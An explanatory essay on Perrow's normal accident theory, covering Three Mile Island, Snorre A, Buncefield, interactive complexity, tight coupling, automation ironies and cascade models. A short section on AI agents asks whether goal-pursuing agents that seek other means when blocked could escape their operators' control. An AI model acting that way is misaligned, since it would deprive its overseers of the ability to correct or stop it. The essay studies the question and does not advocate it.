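# Complex, tightly coupled systems that escape their operators' control, and what AI agents add

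## Operators, hazardous systems and Perrow's theory of accidents

In the sociology of organisations, normal accident theory is an account of why some technologies have serious accidents even when the people who design and run them make no gross mistake. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in full in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow looked at how the whole plant was arranged, while most investigators at the time looked for a broken machine or a careless operator. He argued that in some plants small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, and the trouble spreads faster than anyone can work out what is happening. The operators then lose control of the system for a while, although no part of it is trying to escape. Perrow applied the idea to chemical plants, aircraft,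 ships and weapon systems, and later to financial markets and software.

### How an operator controls a process

An operator is a person who monitors a system in use and can act on it, such as a reactor crew member at a control panel or a driller on an oil platform. Operators seldom see the process itself. They form a picture of what it is doing from instrument readings of temperatures, pressures, levels and valve positions. Based on that picture, they may open a valve, start a pump or shut the plant down. They then compare the new readings with what they expected, and if the two differ, they have reason to revise their picture. Operators keep control as long as they can complete this cycle faster than the process can go wrong.

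They can lose it in three ways: their picture is false, they have no action that works, or they run out of time.

Operators often start to form a false picture of a system when an instrument measures something other than what they assume. At Three Mile Island, as Perrow (1981) recounts in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, a light on the panel indicated whether a relief valve had been sent the signal to close, not whether it had closed. The plant also had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor core. Operators in that position have to guess. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's book, written for a course there, describes how they can come to treat a guess as settled. An operator with ambiguous readings makes a tentative choice and forms a mental model to go with it. If the first few results fit the model, the operator forgets that the choice was tentative.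 Later readings that contradict the model then seem mysterious, and the operator fails to treat them as evidence that it is wrong.

Even a correct understanding of a system does not help a crew that cannot act on it. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, gives an example in a 2010 report on theories of organisational accidents. On 28 November 2004 the crew of Snorre A, a North Sea platform with 261 people aboard, lost control of a gas well while pulling a steel liner out of it. They could not see what was happening underground. The pressure in the drilling mud (the heavy fluid that holds a well's gas down) failed to rise as expected, and the volume of fluid in the well seemed to grow, but that can also happen in normal operation. The first gas alarms were also inconclusive. The crew understood their situation only when somebody saw gas boiling up through the sea. By then they needed more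 mud, but a supply ship coming alongside could have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to force mud into the well, but it was off because it too could have ignited the gas.

A crew that is able to act and to work out what is wrong may still be too late. The steam generators at Three Mile Island, which carried heat away from the reactor, could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow gives 15 minutes for a design from another firm and 30 for yet another. A crew with two minutes has to act on its first idea, without the chance to drop it if it proves wrong that half an hour would allow. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), by engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejects much of Perrow's pessimism but accepts his point that events operators could easily contain in a more forgiving system escalate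 before anyone understands them.

### Three Mile Island and the origin of the theory

Perrow taught at the State University of New York at Stony Brook, moved to Yale in 1981, and wrote mainly about bureaucracies and other large organisations. After the accident, in which more than half of the reactor core melted, a US government commission asked him to contribute to its investigation. According to *A Career That's No Accident*, IEEE Spectrum's profile of him at 81, he agreed readily, although he had never thought about industrial accidents. His paper for the commission covered the organisational side of the event.

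In its final report, the commission blamed nearly everyone, but the operators most of all. Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that built the reactor, argued that one valve had failed and that the crew then did not follow correct procedure. In his 1981 article, Perrow answered that several pieces of equipment had failed, that the design had a major fault, and that the crew had done what some of the industry's own experts thought right at the time. Their decision could be called an error only after people knew what kind of accident it had been.

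In the same article, Perrow wrote that the owners of a plant would like every accident to be "unique", a freak event like a giant earthquake, since nobody is liable for an act of God. Failing that, they want it to be "discrete", meaning that one part broke, the firm will fix it, and the plant can go on running. A third, messier category is the "calculated risk" accident, in which somebody knew of the danger and accepted it. No owner wants the fourth category, the "normal" accident, because the fault then lies in the complexity of the system itself, which repairing a part does not remove.

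Perrow's theory was still incomplete in 1981, when he described parts as "highly interactive" or "tightly coupled" as though the phrases meant the same thing. He separated them in his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*. By then he had widened his search and, according to the book's abstract, found that neither engineers nor social scientists had a coherent theory of accidents, so he set out to develop one. The book's cases range from nuclear power and marine transport to work with DNA.

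### Component failure accidents and system accidents

In a component failure accident, one or more components fail and the accident follows along an expected path. In the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) counts design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and the environment as components. He gives the example of a crane that carries a heavy load over a boiler. If the cable breaks, the load drops on the boiler. This isn't a planned step in production, but the crane operator can see exactly what would happen and tries to keep the load clear of the boiler.

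In a system accident, or normal accident, several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. Each failure may be trivial and may have a backup that would have handled it if it had happened alone.

The distinction matters for safety work because engineers can search for component failures methodically. In a failure mode and effects analysis, as SINTEF explains, the analyst takes one component at a time, lists the ways it can fail and traces what follows. Combinations of failures are too numerous to examine this way. A plant with 1,000 components has 1,000 single failures to examine, if each can fail in only one way, but about 166 million possible combinations of three failures and about 41 billion of four. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that their plant had one or two thousand valves alone. Most combinations of failures are harmless, but the analyst cannot know which ones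 without understanding how the parts would affect one another, and in some systems nobody fully understands this.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because he thought they were inherent in the system. Many readers have misunderstood the word, which he said was not a "statement of frequency". In his book he compares these accidents to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He had been less careful in a 1981 article, where he called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare" and predicted about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. In the book he describes them as uncommon, even rare, and replaces the predicted rate with a claim about what the system makes possible. That claim is harder to refute, which is one reason scholars still argue over whether such accidents are inevitable.

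The term also does not refer to the size of a disaster. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow (2001) reviews the best-known catastrophes of the years after his book: the gas release at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. He concludes that none of them was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes in every one. Component failure accidents are also far more frequent than system accidents. The theory therefore explains a small class of accidents, and it is interesting for its claim that better training and better parts will not eliminate that class.

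Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow's definition covers failures that interact, but not dangerous interactions between parts that are all working as their designers intended.

### Interactive complexity, tight coupling and Perrow's chart

Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a linear interaction, by contrast, one part affects another in the expected, visible sequence of operation. Perrow insists that complexity is a matter of degree. Linear interactions are by far the majority in every system, even a nuclear plant, but complex systems have more of the unplanned kind than other systems do. He also distinguishes complexity from technical sophistication. Building a fighter aircraft is very difficult, but the work follows a linear sequence.

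A system is tightly coupled when there is little time, slack or alternatives between its parts, so a change in one quickly forces a change in the next. An electricity grid is tightly coupled because generators must produce power at the moment customers use it, and storing it is usually too expensive (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018).

Perrow held that a normal accident needs both complexity and tight coupling. In an example from Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents*, two failures start a fire and also silence the fire alarm. This interaction is very unexpected, but if the fire burns slowly, someone may still have time to find it and prevent serious harm.

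Perrow drew the two properties as the axes of a chart, with interactions running from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. A dam is at the top left. When part of a dam gives way, engineers understand what is happening, but they cannot isolate the damage, and other parts follow. An assembly line is at the bottom left, since a fault in the middle of the line will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near its end, and the work can wait while somebody deals with it. A university is at the bottom right. Its departments, committees and students affect one another in many unplanned ways, but little depends on speed. A colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, students can take courses in a different order, and the dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant is at the top right, where Perrow expected system accidents because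 interactions are unplanned and there is no time to understand them. He recommended drastically redesigning or abandoning the systems there with the greatest potential for catastrophe, though he told IEEE Spectrum late in life that nuclear plants could be made safer than he had thought.

Perrow placed each system on the chart by his own judgement. He had no scale for either property, so he could not show that a chemical plant is, say, twice as complex as a dam. In his 2001 entry, Perrow credits Wolf and Berniker's 1999 study of chemical plants, which came fifteen years after his book, with turning complexity and coupling into quantities that a researcher could assess. Without a measure, hindsight can affect where a system is placed, because a surprising accident makes the system look complex afterwards. At Snorre A, for example, the people who planned the work considered the well somewhat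 complex and the operation nothing special, which would put the platform at the top left, beside the dam. After the blow-out, SINTEF found interactions of the sort that belong at the top right, and suggested that both properties can change over time more than Perrow had implied.

The axes may also not be independent. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, because a part closely linked to many others can disturb them in more ways. If that were always true, the top left cell would be nearly empty. The dam suggests that it is only a tendency, since links can be tight but still few and easy to see. The chart is much less useful for ranking systems than for asking two different questions about each one: how well its operators can understand a disturbance, and how long they have to do so.

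### Systems without goals, and AI agents

Perrow's explanation of accidents does not require a system to pursue goals. Pursuing a goal, in the fuller sense, means choosing actions by their expected effect on an objective and trying other means when one is blocked. Automatic controls in reactors and chemical plants hold a temperature or a pressure at a set value, which one could call a goal, but a thermostat that a technician has disconnected does not look for another way to heat the room. People pursue goals in the fuller sense all the time, and an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools to complete a task) may do so as well.

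Perrow came close to this distinction. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government drew him into studies of preparedness for terrorism. He told IEEE Spectrum that terrorists hit large, complex organisations much as natural disasters and industrial accidents do, except that terrorists can study the results as well as the victims can and use what they learn in the next attack. A stuck valve does not adapt in this way, so a crew that finds it can work around it permanently. It is an open question whether AI agents get out of control as a reactor does, through surprising interactions and lack of time, or whether the search for other means adds a way of escaping control that complexity and coupling do not describe.

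## Interactive complexity: how small failures combine beyond an operator's understanding

Engineers place machinery close together to save space, reuse heat to save fuel and run several systems from one supply to save money. These choices make the plant interactively complex, usually unintentionally, because they give its parts new ways to affect one another. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow lists features like these beside their opposites in linear systems, such as dedicated connections, direct information and controls that each serve a single purpose.

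### Sources of complexity

Parts with no connection in the process can still interact because they are close together. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan and stopped the flow of coolant to the core, part of which melted. Dulac and colleagues recount that engineers had installed the piece as an extra safety feature. People can also be too close to equipment. An operator at Three Mile Island once caused a minor accident by bumping into some switches while investigating a problem.

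A common-mode connection is a part, supply, design or location that several functions depend on, so they can fail together. American regulators came to require new nuclear plants to withstand a large earthquake or an airliner crash, but Perrow noted that the requirement applied only to the reactor building. The auxiliary buildings, and the pipes that would bring cooling water from them in an emergency, generally had no such protection. A single earthquake could therefore disable both the normal system and its backup.

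In a feedback loop, a part's effects come back to influence it. Chemical plants create such loops when they use waste heat from a late step to warm an earlier one, because a disturbance can then travel backwards through the process. Automatic controllers also use feedback, and Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that they can camouflage a failure by counteracting its effects, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. If a tank leaks, for example, the controller lets in more water, and the level stays normal until the leak exceeds what the fully open inlet valve can supply.

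Controls interact when the right setting for one depends on the state of others. Later in the Three Mile Island accident, a supervisor's decision about one valve depended on a water reserve and a backup system elsewhere in the plant. He worried that he was running short of cooling water, and he did not trust the backup cooling system because its valves might leak, so he vented radioactive gas to relieve the pressure in a tank. The plume almost led to an evacuation order.

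Information is indirect when operators have to infer a condition from something else. The crew at Three Mile Island believed that some radioactive waste was draining into one tank, but it was going into another, which overflowed. When a technician got some liquid on his hands while taking a sample, colleagues checked him for exposure, and that was the only reason the crew learned the liquid was not radioactive.

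Designers, like operators, can have a limited understanding of a system. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet on 28 April 1988. Its designers had divided the metal skin into ten-inch panels, with straps around them to redirect cracks. They expected any rupture to open one small flap and release the cabin pressure safely. Engineers also believed that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them long before the fuselage could burst. Downer regards these beliefs as well founded, although they proved false, and calls the result an "epistemic accident". In a normal accident, he argues, familiar kinds of failure combine in an unfamiliar way, so the accident rarely challenges what engineers know.

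Indirect information and limited understanding depend on people as much as on machinery. A new gauge, or a better theory of how metal cracks, makes a system less complex in Perrow's sense even if its physical layout stays the same. Complexity can therefore decline with experience. Perrow thinks most systems become more linear over time, and he gives the example of the jet engine, which is more linear than the piston engine.

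### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two water circuits. High-pressure water in the primary circuit carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boiled water in the second circuit to make steam for a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the primary circuit, held water with a cushion of steam above it that absorbed changes in pressure. If the tank filled completely, or "went solid" in the operators' phrase, the cushion would be gone and a surge could damage the plant. Operators learned to prevent this. They also used the pressurizer's water level to judge whether the core was covered, because they had no gauge for the water level in the core itself.

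According to the President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators began to stop at 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. Perrow thinks the trigger was probably a faulty check valve, which let water into the equipment that purified the feedwater. Staff had noticed this fault before and tried to repair it. The turbine shut down automatically. The crew knew at once that the pumps had stopped, and they had a standard response.

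Emergency pumps started, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. But no water was reaching the steam generators, because a valve was shut on each of the two supply lines. According to Perrow, somebody had closed both valves for a routine test and not reopened them. Two lights on the panel showed the valves' position, but a maintenance tag covered one, and nobody could explain why the operator missed the other. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes and opened them.

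Meanwhile the primary circuit had overheated, its pressure had risen, and the relief valve on top of the pressurizer had opened, as it should. After 13 seconds the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. The crew could not tell this from the panel light, which showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. The utility had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve. Operators could also check the temperature of the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so a hot pipe was weak evidence that the valve was stuck open.

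Perrow counts four failures: the feedwater fault, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any one of the four by itself.

The crew's training then made the situation worse. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which force water into the reactor. The circuit was losing water through the open valve, but the water level in the pressurizer kept rising because some of the remaining water turned to steam as the pressure fell, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators concluded from the rising level that the circuit was getting too full. About two and a half minutes after the injection pumps started, they shut one down and cut back the flow from the rest, as they had learned to do when the pressurizer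 was about to fill completely with water. From then on, more water left the reactor than entered it.

At this point the crew could see low pressure in the reactor and a high level in the pressurizer, two readings that seemed to contradict each other. Even a Babcock & Wilcox official who blamed the operators called the instruments' behaviour mysterious. The crew found a familiar explanation for each reading. One supervisor testified that they attributed the low pressure to "shrink", the contraction of water as it cools, because they had just opened the feedwater valves quickly.

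After about an hour, the main coolant pumps began to vibrate because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The crew switched them off in two stages to protect them, the last pair at 5:41. With no flow past it, the core heated up and the water around it boiled away. At 6:22, somebody closed a second valve in line with the relief valve, which stopped the leak after two hours and 22 minutes. Perrow credits a man who had just arrived with discovering that the relief valve was open, and thinks all of the core could have melted without him. The newcomer had much the same instruments as the others, but he had not taken part in two hours of decisions that assumed the valve was closed, which probably made it easier for him to doubt that assumption.

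Even then, people in the same plant believed different things about its condition. One supervisor thought that morning that the core was badly damaged, but he did not tell anyone else there. Others reached that conclusion one or two days later, and some of the utility's officials not until the following week. During the first day, burning hydrogen caused a sudden pressure spike that set off a safeguard system. Hot zirconium in the core had produced the hydrogen by reacting with steam. An operator testified that the crew had dismissed the spike as a possible instrument fault. That guess was reasonable, since other instruments were malfunctioning and the plant's designers had not foreseen the zirconium reaction.

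### Counting the combinations

A large plant often has several faults at once. Suppose it has 1,000 parts and each is faulty 0.1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, one part is faulty at any moment. The chance that none is faulty is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, and the chance that exactly one is faulty is also about 37%. Two or more faults are present the remaining 26% of the time. The assumed rate is plausible at least for valves, since staff at Three Mile Island expected that one or two of the plant's thousand or more valves would sometimes be out of position.

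| Faults present together | Possible combinations among 1,000 parts | Chance of at least this many faults at a given moment | Time to test every combination at one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 26% | 347 days |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 8% | 316 years |
| 4 | about 41.4 billion | 2% | about 79,000 years |

Nearly all of these combinations are harmless. Two faults can do more damage together than separately only if the parts affect each other, or if one part is a safeguard against the failure of the other. Most pairs of parts in a large plant aren't related in either way. For example, a burnt-out lamp in a corridor does not make a leaking pump worse. Even a dangerous pair may do no harm while the plant needs neither part. So plants can run for years with a few faults, and operators learn from experience that faults seldom matter.

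The dangerous combinations are hard to find because they look like the harmless ones. A test at one power level may miss what the same faults would do at another, or if they occurred in the opposite order. Engineers cannot test many combinations on a real plant without risking the accident they are looking for. They can use a simulator, but it reproduces only the interactions its programmers knew about. A simulator without the zirconium reaction, for example, would never show a hydrogen explosion. According to Perrow, the nuclear industry trained operators on accidents the design anticipated, which generally had one main cause, and did not simulate multiple failures.

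Rare combinations of faults can still produce accidents regularly across an industry. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant has 1,000 parts and that one in 10,000 pairs of parts is dangerous if both are faulty at once. The plant then has about 50 dangerous pairs. If the chance that both parts of any given pair are faulty at once is one in a million, the chance that this is true of at least one dangerous pair is about one in 20,000. If a new set of faults arises each day, the plant has a 1.8% chance of such an accident in a year, and an industry with 70 similar plants should expect slightly more than one a year. Downer defends Perrow with a similar argument, that a billion-to-one coincidence becomes almost inevitable in a system that allows billions of interactions.

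Real parts do not fail independently, and common-mode connections can make some combinations of failures far more likely than this calculation suggests. If two parts rely on the same supply, and it is down one ten-thousandth of the time, they fail together at least that often, which is a hundred times the rate calculated for two independent parts.

The count does not prove that such accidents are unavoidable. Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argue that they can rule out whole classes of accidents by analyzing hazards, without listing their causes. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink. At Three Mile Island, a direct measurement of the water in the core would have warned the crew, whatever combination of faults had drained it. However, Perrow reports that a Babcock &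 Wilcox official was reluctant to add such an instrument because it would increase other problems.

### Automation and the operator's skills

Many designers have tried to deal with human error by automating as much of the process as they can. Bainbridge argued that this can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operator's job is then to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, but someone who seldom controls the process by hand loses the skills to do so.

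Bainbridge wrote that an expert operator who has only watched a process for months may have become inexperienced again. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. If the process swings after a manual adjustment, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was clumsy. And since people usually take over because something has already gone wrong, they need more skill than in normal running.

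People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. In an emergency, they may not be able to recall what they were taught in a classroom but never practiced. Bainbridge suspected that automated plants of the early 1980s worked as well as they did because former manual operators were monitoring them. Later generations of operators would not have that experience.

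Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. People on manual control would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from a machine has had no such preparation. Even when the crew understands the situation correctly, a newcomer has to spend time catching up. The newcomer at Three Mile Island saw what the others had missed, but he had an advantage only because the crew's picture was wrong.

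Monitoring is also hard. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody then has to notice when the alarms stop working, and too many alarms confuse operators. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking in what they mean. When a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can, the operator cannot check them as they happen and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

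She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training should teach general problem-solving strategies. She found it odd to drill operators in following instructions when they were there to handle what the instructions left out. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her last irony was that the best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to identify where these ironies persisted.

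Bainbridge's argument implies that complexity depends partly on how people divide the work between operators and automation. A combination of faults that an experienced manual operator would recognise may be incomprehensible to someone who has only watched the plant run automatically.

### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents* that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, 2019). In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins agrees that blaming the operators is a mistake but rejects Perrow's explanation. He argues that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain the accident. This matters for Perrow's whole theory because Hopkins thinks that the theory applies to few accidents and that Three Mile Island is the model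 case.

Much of the evidence for Hopkins's view is in Perrow's own 1981 article. On 24 September 1977 the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. The operators there also saw the pressurizer level rise and cut back the injection pumps. They found the faulty valve before the core was damaged, helped by the reactor running at only about 9% of capacity. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer who investigated warned his colleagues about cutting back the pumps too early, and his superior pressed for a notice to all plants with this equipment. The proposal stalled for months in the customer services department. Separately, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, described the dangerous sequence in a memo. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978, eleven months before the accident, and took nine months to reply that it had already considered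 these matters.

The President's Commission likewise found that the operators' training was deficient and had left them unprepared for what should have been a minor incident.

Perrow replied that a warning stands out only when people already know which accident it warned of. Utilities were sending the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about 2,000 reports a year on events that might affect safety, and the commission had no good system for analysing them. Downer makes the same point about faults, which before an accident look like countless other irregularities in a working plant. Perrow also denied that the correct advice was obvious. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox opposed the notice because they feared, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, that leaving the pumps on would make the pressurizer go solid. After the accident the firm told operators to keep the pumps running. Within months that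 instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the firm revised it back towards the old one.

The volume of reports explains why a regulator might overlook a warning, but the engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had identified this sequence of events before the accident and argued for months that other plants should hear about it. Even a notice that only described what happened at Davis-Besse would have given the crew a reason to suspect the valve, whatever it said about the pumps. The accident in this form was therefore probably preventable. The reversal of the instructions is better evidence for Perrow, because it shows that experts who knew exactly what had gone wrong still could not write a rule that was safe in every similar case.

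Whether the accident also counts as "normal" depends on how strictly one takes Perrow's condition that nobody anticipated the interaction. The crew on duty had not anticipated it, but a few engineers elsewhere had. Hopkins complains in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory's ill-defined concepts leave it unclear which accidents it covers, and the theory's model case seems to support him.

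Perrow has a further answer that does not depend on the classification. In *Accidents, Normal* he concedes that the company running the plant does not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents, but he maintains that one was eventually inevitable even if it had. Both explanations can be true. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a short commentary on the theory, points out that complexity and tight coupling are lasting states of a system, which cannot produce an accident without some event to set it off. A plant's design may determine which small failures are dangerous, while its management affects how many occur and how long they go unnoticed. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to compare plants of the same design under better and worse management, including plants that never had a serious accident. Perrow observed that investigators instead blame an accident on conditions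 they find at the plant that failed, without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and ran safely.

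## Tight coupling: how failures spread faster than operators can respond

The crew at Three Mile Island took more than two hours to stop the leak. Such a delay does more harm when a plant's parts are tightly coupled, because the plant changes faster in the meantime.

### The marks of tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow describes several features of a tightly coupled system. Operators cannot delay its processes while they investigate a problem. Reactions in a chemical plant, for example, are almost instantaneous. Its steps must follow a fixed order, so nobody can do a later step while someone repairs an earlier one. Its design also allows only one way to reach the goal, which Perrow calls "unifinality".

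A tightly coupled system has little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a loosely coupled system, people can waste some of each without doing much harm, so they usually have some to spare when something goes wrong.

The remaining mark of tight coupling concerns buffers, which absorb a disturbance before it reaches the next part. People can often improvise buffers in a loosely coupled system, but in a tightly coupled one buffers mostly exist only if somebody designed them in. At DuPont's works on the Brandywine river in Delaware, where explosions were frequent in the nineteenth century, the builders made the walls facing the river flimsy so that a blast would go out over the water and spare the neighbouring powder sheds. This protection had to be built in beforehand because nobody could have improvised it once the powder was burning.

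Perrow allows that operators of tightly coupled systems can sometimes improvise. Staff at Three Mile Island kept coolant circulating with two pumps that weren't designed to cool a core or withstand such intense radiation. One soon failed, but the other ran for days, until the coolant could circulate naturally. Perrow also sees a drawback in loose coupling, because designers count on people to improvise and so leave out even obvious safety devices.

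### Time needed and time available

Operators can keep control of a disturbance if they satisfy this condition:

**time to detect + time to understand + time to act < time until the process is beyond recovery**

The time needed to act includes the time the action needs to take effect. Suppose a vessel has 60 cubic metres of empty space above the liquid and is filling by mistake at 2 cubic metres a minute. It will overflow in 30 minutes. An operator needs 2 minutes to notice, 7 to work out which valve is responsible and 3 to close it, for a total of 12 minutes, which leaves 18 to spare.

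Suppose the owner halves the vessel's headroom and doubles the fill rate. The vessel then overflows after 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 minutes, 4.5 minutes before the operator can stop it. Either change alone would have left 15 minutes, which is enough. Two engineers could each correctly approve one change without noticing that the two together leave the operator too little time to respond. A faster valve would not solve this, because the operator needs 9 minutes just to notice and understand the problem.

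Engineers set the alarms on real tanks in much the same way. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), British guidance for fuel depots, requires that an operator be able to observe an alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the "point of no return". In one example, a tank 20 metres high fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic cut-off takes two minutes to stop the flow, during which 40 cubic metres enter, so the engineers set it 8 centimetres below the overfill level. They set the operator's alarm 20 centimetres below the cut-off, which gives the operator five minutes before the cut-off triggers. In another example, for a tank without an automatic cut-off, a company timed its staff in emergency exercises and cautiously allowed ten minutes for a response.

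Such figures can be optimistic. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that the correct response to an alarm often seems obvious to risk assessors. It says they should consider a new operator, or an experienced one who has never seen that alarm. Without a formal assessment, they may not assume that an ordinary alarm and its operator will fail less than one time in ten.

The guidance followed an accident in which the operators had plenty of time to act but did not know they needed to. *Buncefield*, a report by the British regulators known as the Competent Authority, describes how a petrol tank at a depot in Hertfordshire overflowed on 11 December 2005. At 3:05 a.m., the level gauge stuck while the tank was filling. Its alarms depended on the same reading, so they stayed silent, and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and the vapour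 exploded just after 6:01, injuring over 40 people. The supervisors had two and a half hours to prevent the overflow, but they would have needed longer than that just to detect the problem.

They could not have calculated the remaining time correctly anyway, because the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge shortly before the explosion. A hundred cubic metres of spare room fills in 11 minutes at the first rate and in less than 7 at the second.

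### A simple model of cascades

A vessel that fills steadily gets worse at a constant rate. In a cascade, each failure can trigger others, and the trouble may grow faster the longer it continues. Suppose each failure triggers R others on average. One initial failure then leads to R failures in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total is

**1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)**

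The expected total is 2 failures when R is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. A small increase in R therefore adds far more failures in a system near the limit than in one with plenty of margin. Raising R from 0.5 to 0.55 adds about 0.2 expected failures, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 10.

When R is 1 or more, the expected size of a cascade is infinite, but many cascades still stop early by chance. If R is 1.1 and the number of failures each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent random events), about 82% of cascades die out. A record of small, self-limiting failures is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1. A real system has a finite number of parts, so its cascades cannot grow forever. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) describes a distribution of blackout sizes with two peaks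 when R is above 1, because a cascade tends either to stop early or to spread through much of the system.

The formula illustrates how failures spread and isn't Perrow's own, but engineers do use branching models to study power cuts. In *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) estimated R from 14 years of records at a large North American utility. They treated power-line outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and started a new generation after any gap of more than a minute. The 10,942 automatic outages formed 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first generation. R was 0.28 on average, which gives about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. Cascading still made large events much more common. While 0.2% of cascades began with more than five outages, 2.7% had more than five by the end.

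R was 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in those with it. Part of the difference may arise because a storm can bring down several lines separately within an hour, and the method counts the later outages as consequences of the earlier ones.

*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) explains that a branching process does not represent the physics of the failures, the layout of the network or the operators' response. The simple version also keeps R constant, although each lost line can increase the load on the remaining ones. And it assumes that each failure has its effects separately, so it cannot represent failures that are dangerous only in combination, which are central to Perrow's theory.

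The model also leaves out how long each generation of failures takes. Suppose R is 2 and operators need 12 minutes to stop a cascade. If each generation takes four minutes, 15 parts will have failed by then. If each takes one minute, 8,191 will have failed, or the whole system if it has fewer parts. Tight coupling can make a cascade worse both by raising R and by shortening the generations. In a retry storm, where computers repeat failed requests and overload a network further, a generation may last only seconds.

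### How complexity and coupling depend on each other

Operators of a complex system need more time to respond, mainly because diagnosis takes longer, and tight coupling gives them less. If a misleading gauge means the operator of the hypothetical vessel takes 15 minutes to understand the problem, instead of the 7 a plain fault would take, the total time needed rises from 12 minutes to 20.

| Time until overflow | Plain fault (12 minutes needed) | Confusing fault (20 minutes needed) |
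|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 18 minutes to spare | 10 minutes to spare |
| 15 minutes | 3 minutes to spare | 5 minutes too late |
| 7.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes too late | 12.5 minutes too late |

With 30 minutes available, the operator can deal with either fault. With 15, only the confusing fault leads to an overflow. The bottom row shows that very tight coupling can leave an operator too little time to deal with even a plain fault. But engineers can foresee a plain fault and install an automatic cut-off that responds in time.

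People can also prepare for a foreseeable failure that nobody can stop. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow contrasts two dam disasters. About 3,000 people died at the Vaiont dam in Italy, where there was no warning, but only a few died at the Grand Teton dam in the United States, where people had a few hours' notice. When a tightly coupled system is not complex, people can work out beforehand how to survive its failure, but the failure can still kill thousands if they have not done so.

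Complex systems can survive failures when their parts are loosely coupled, as in Perrow's example of the university. He later examined a much larger case, the turn of the year 2000, when many computers could not handle the new date. Some cash machines, credit card systems, power plants and traffic lights failed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. The episode is an imperfect test of that conclusion, because programmers had repaired many systems in advance and people everywhere were watching for trouble.

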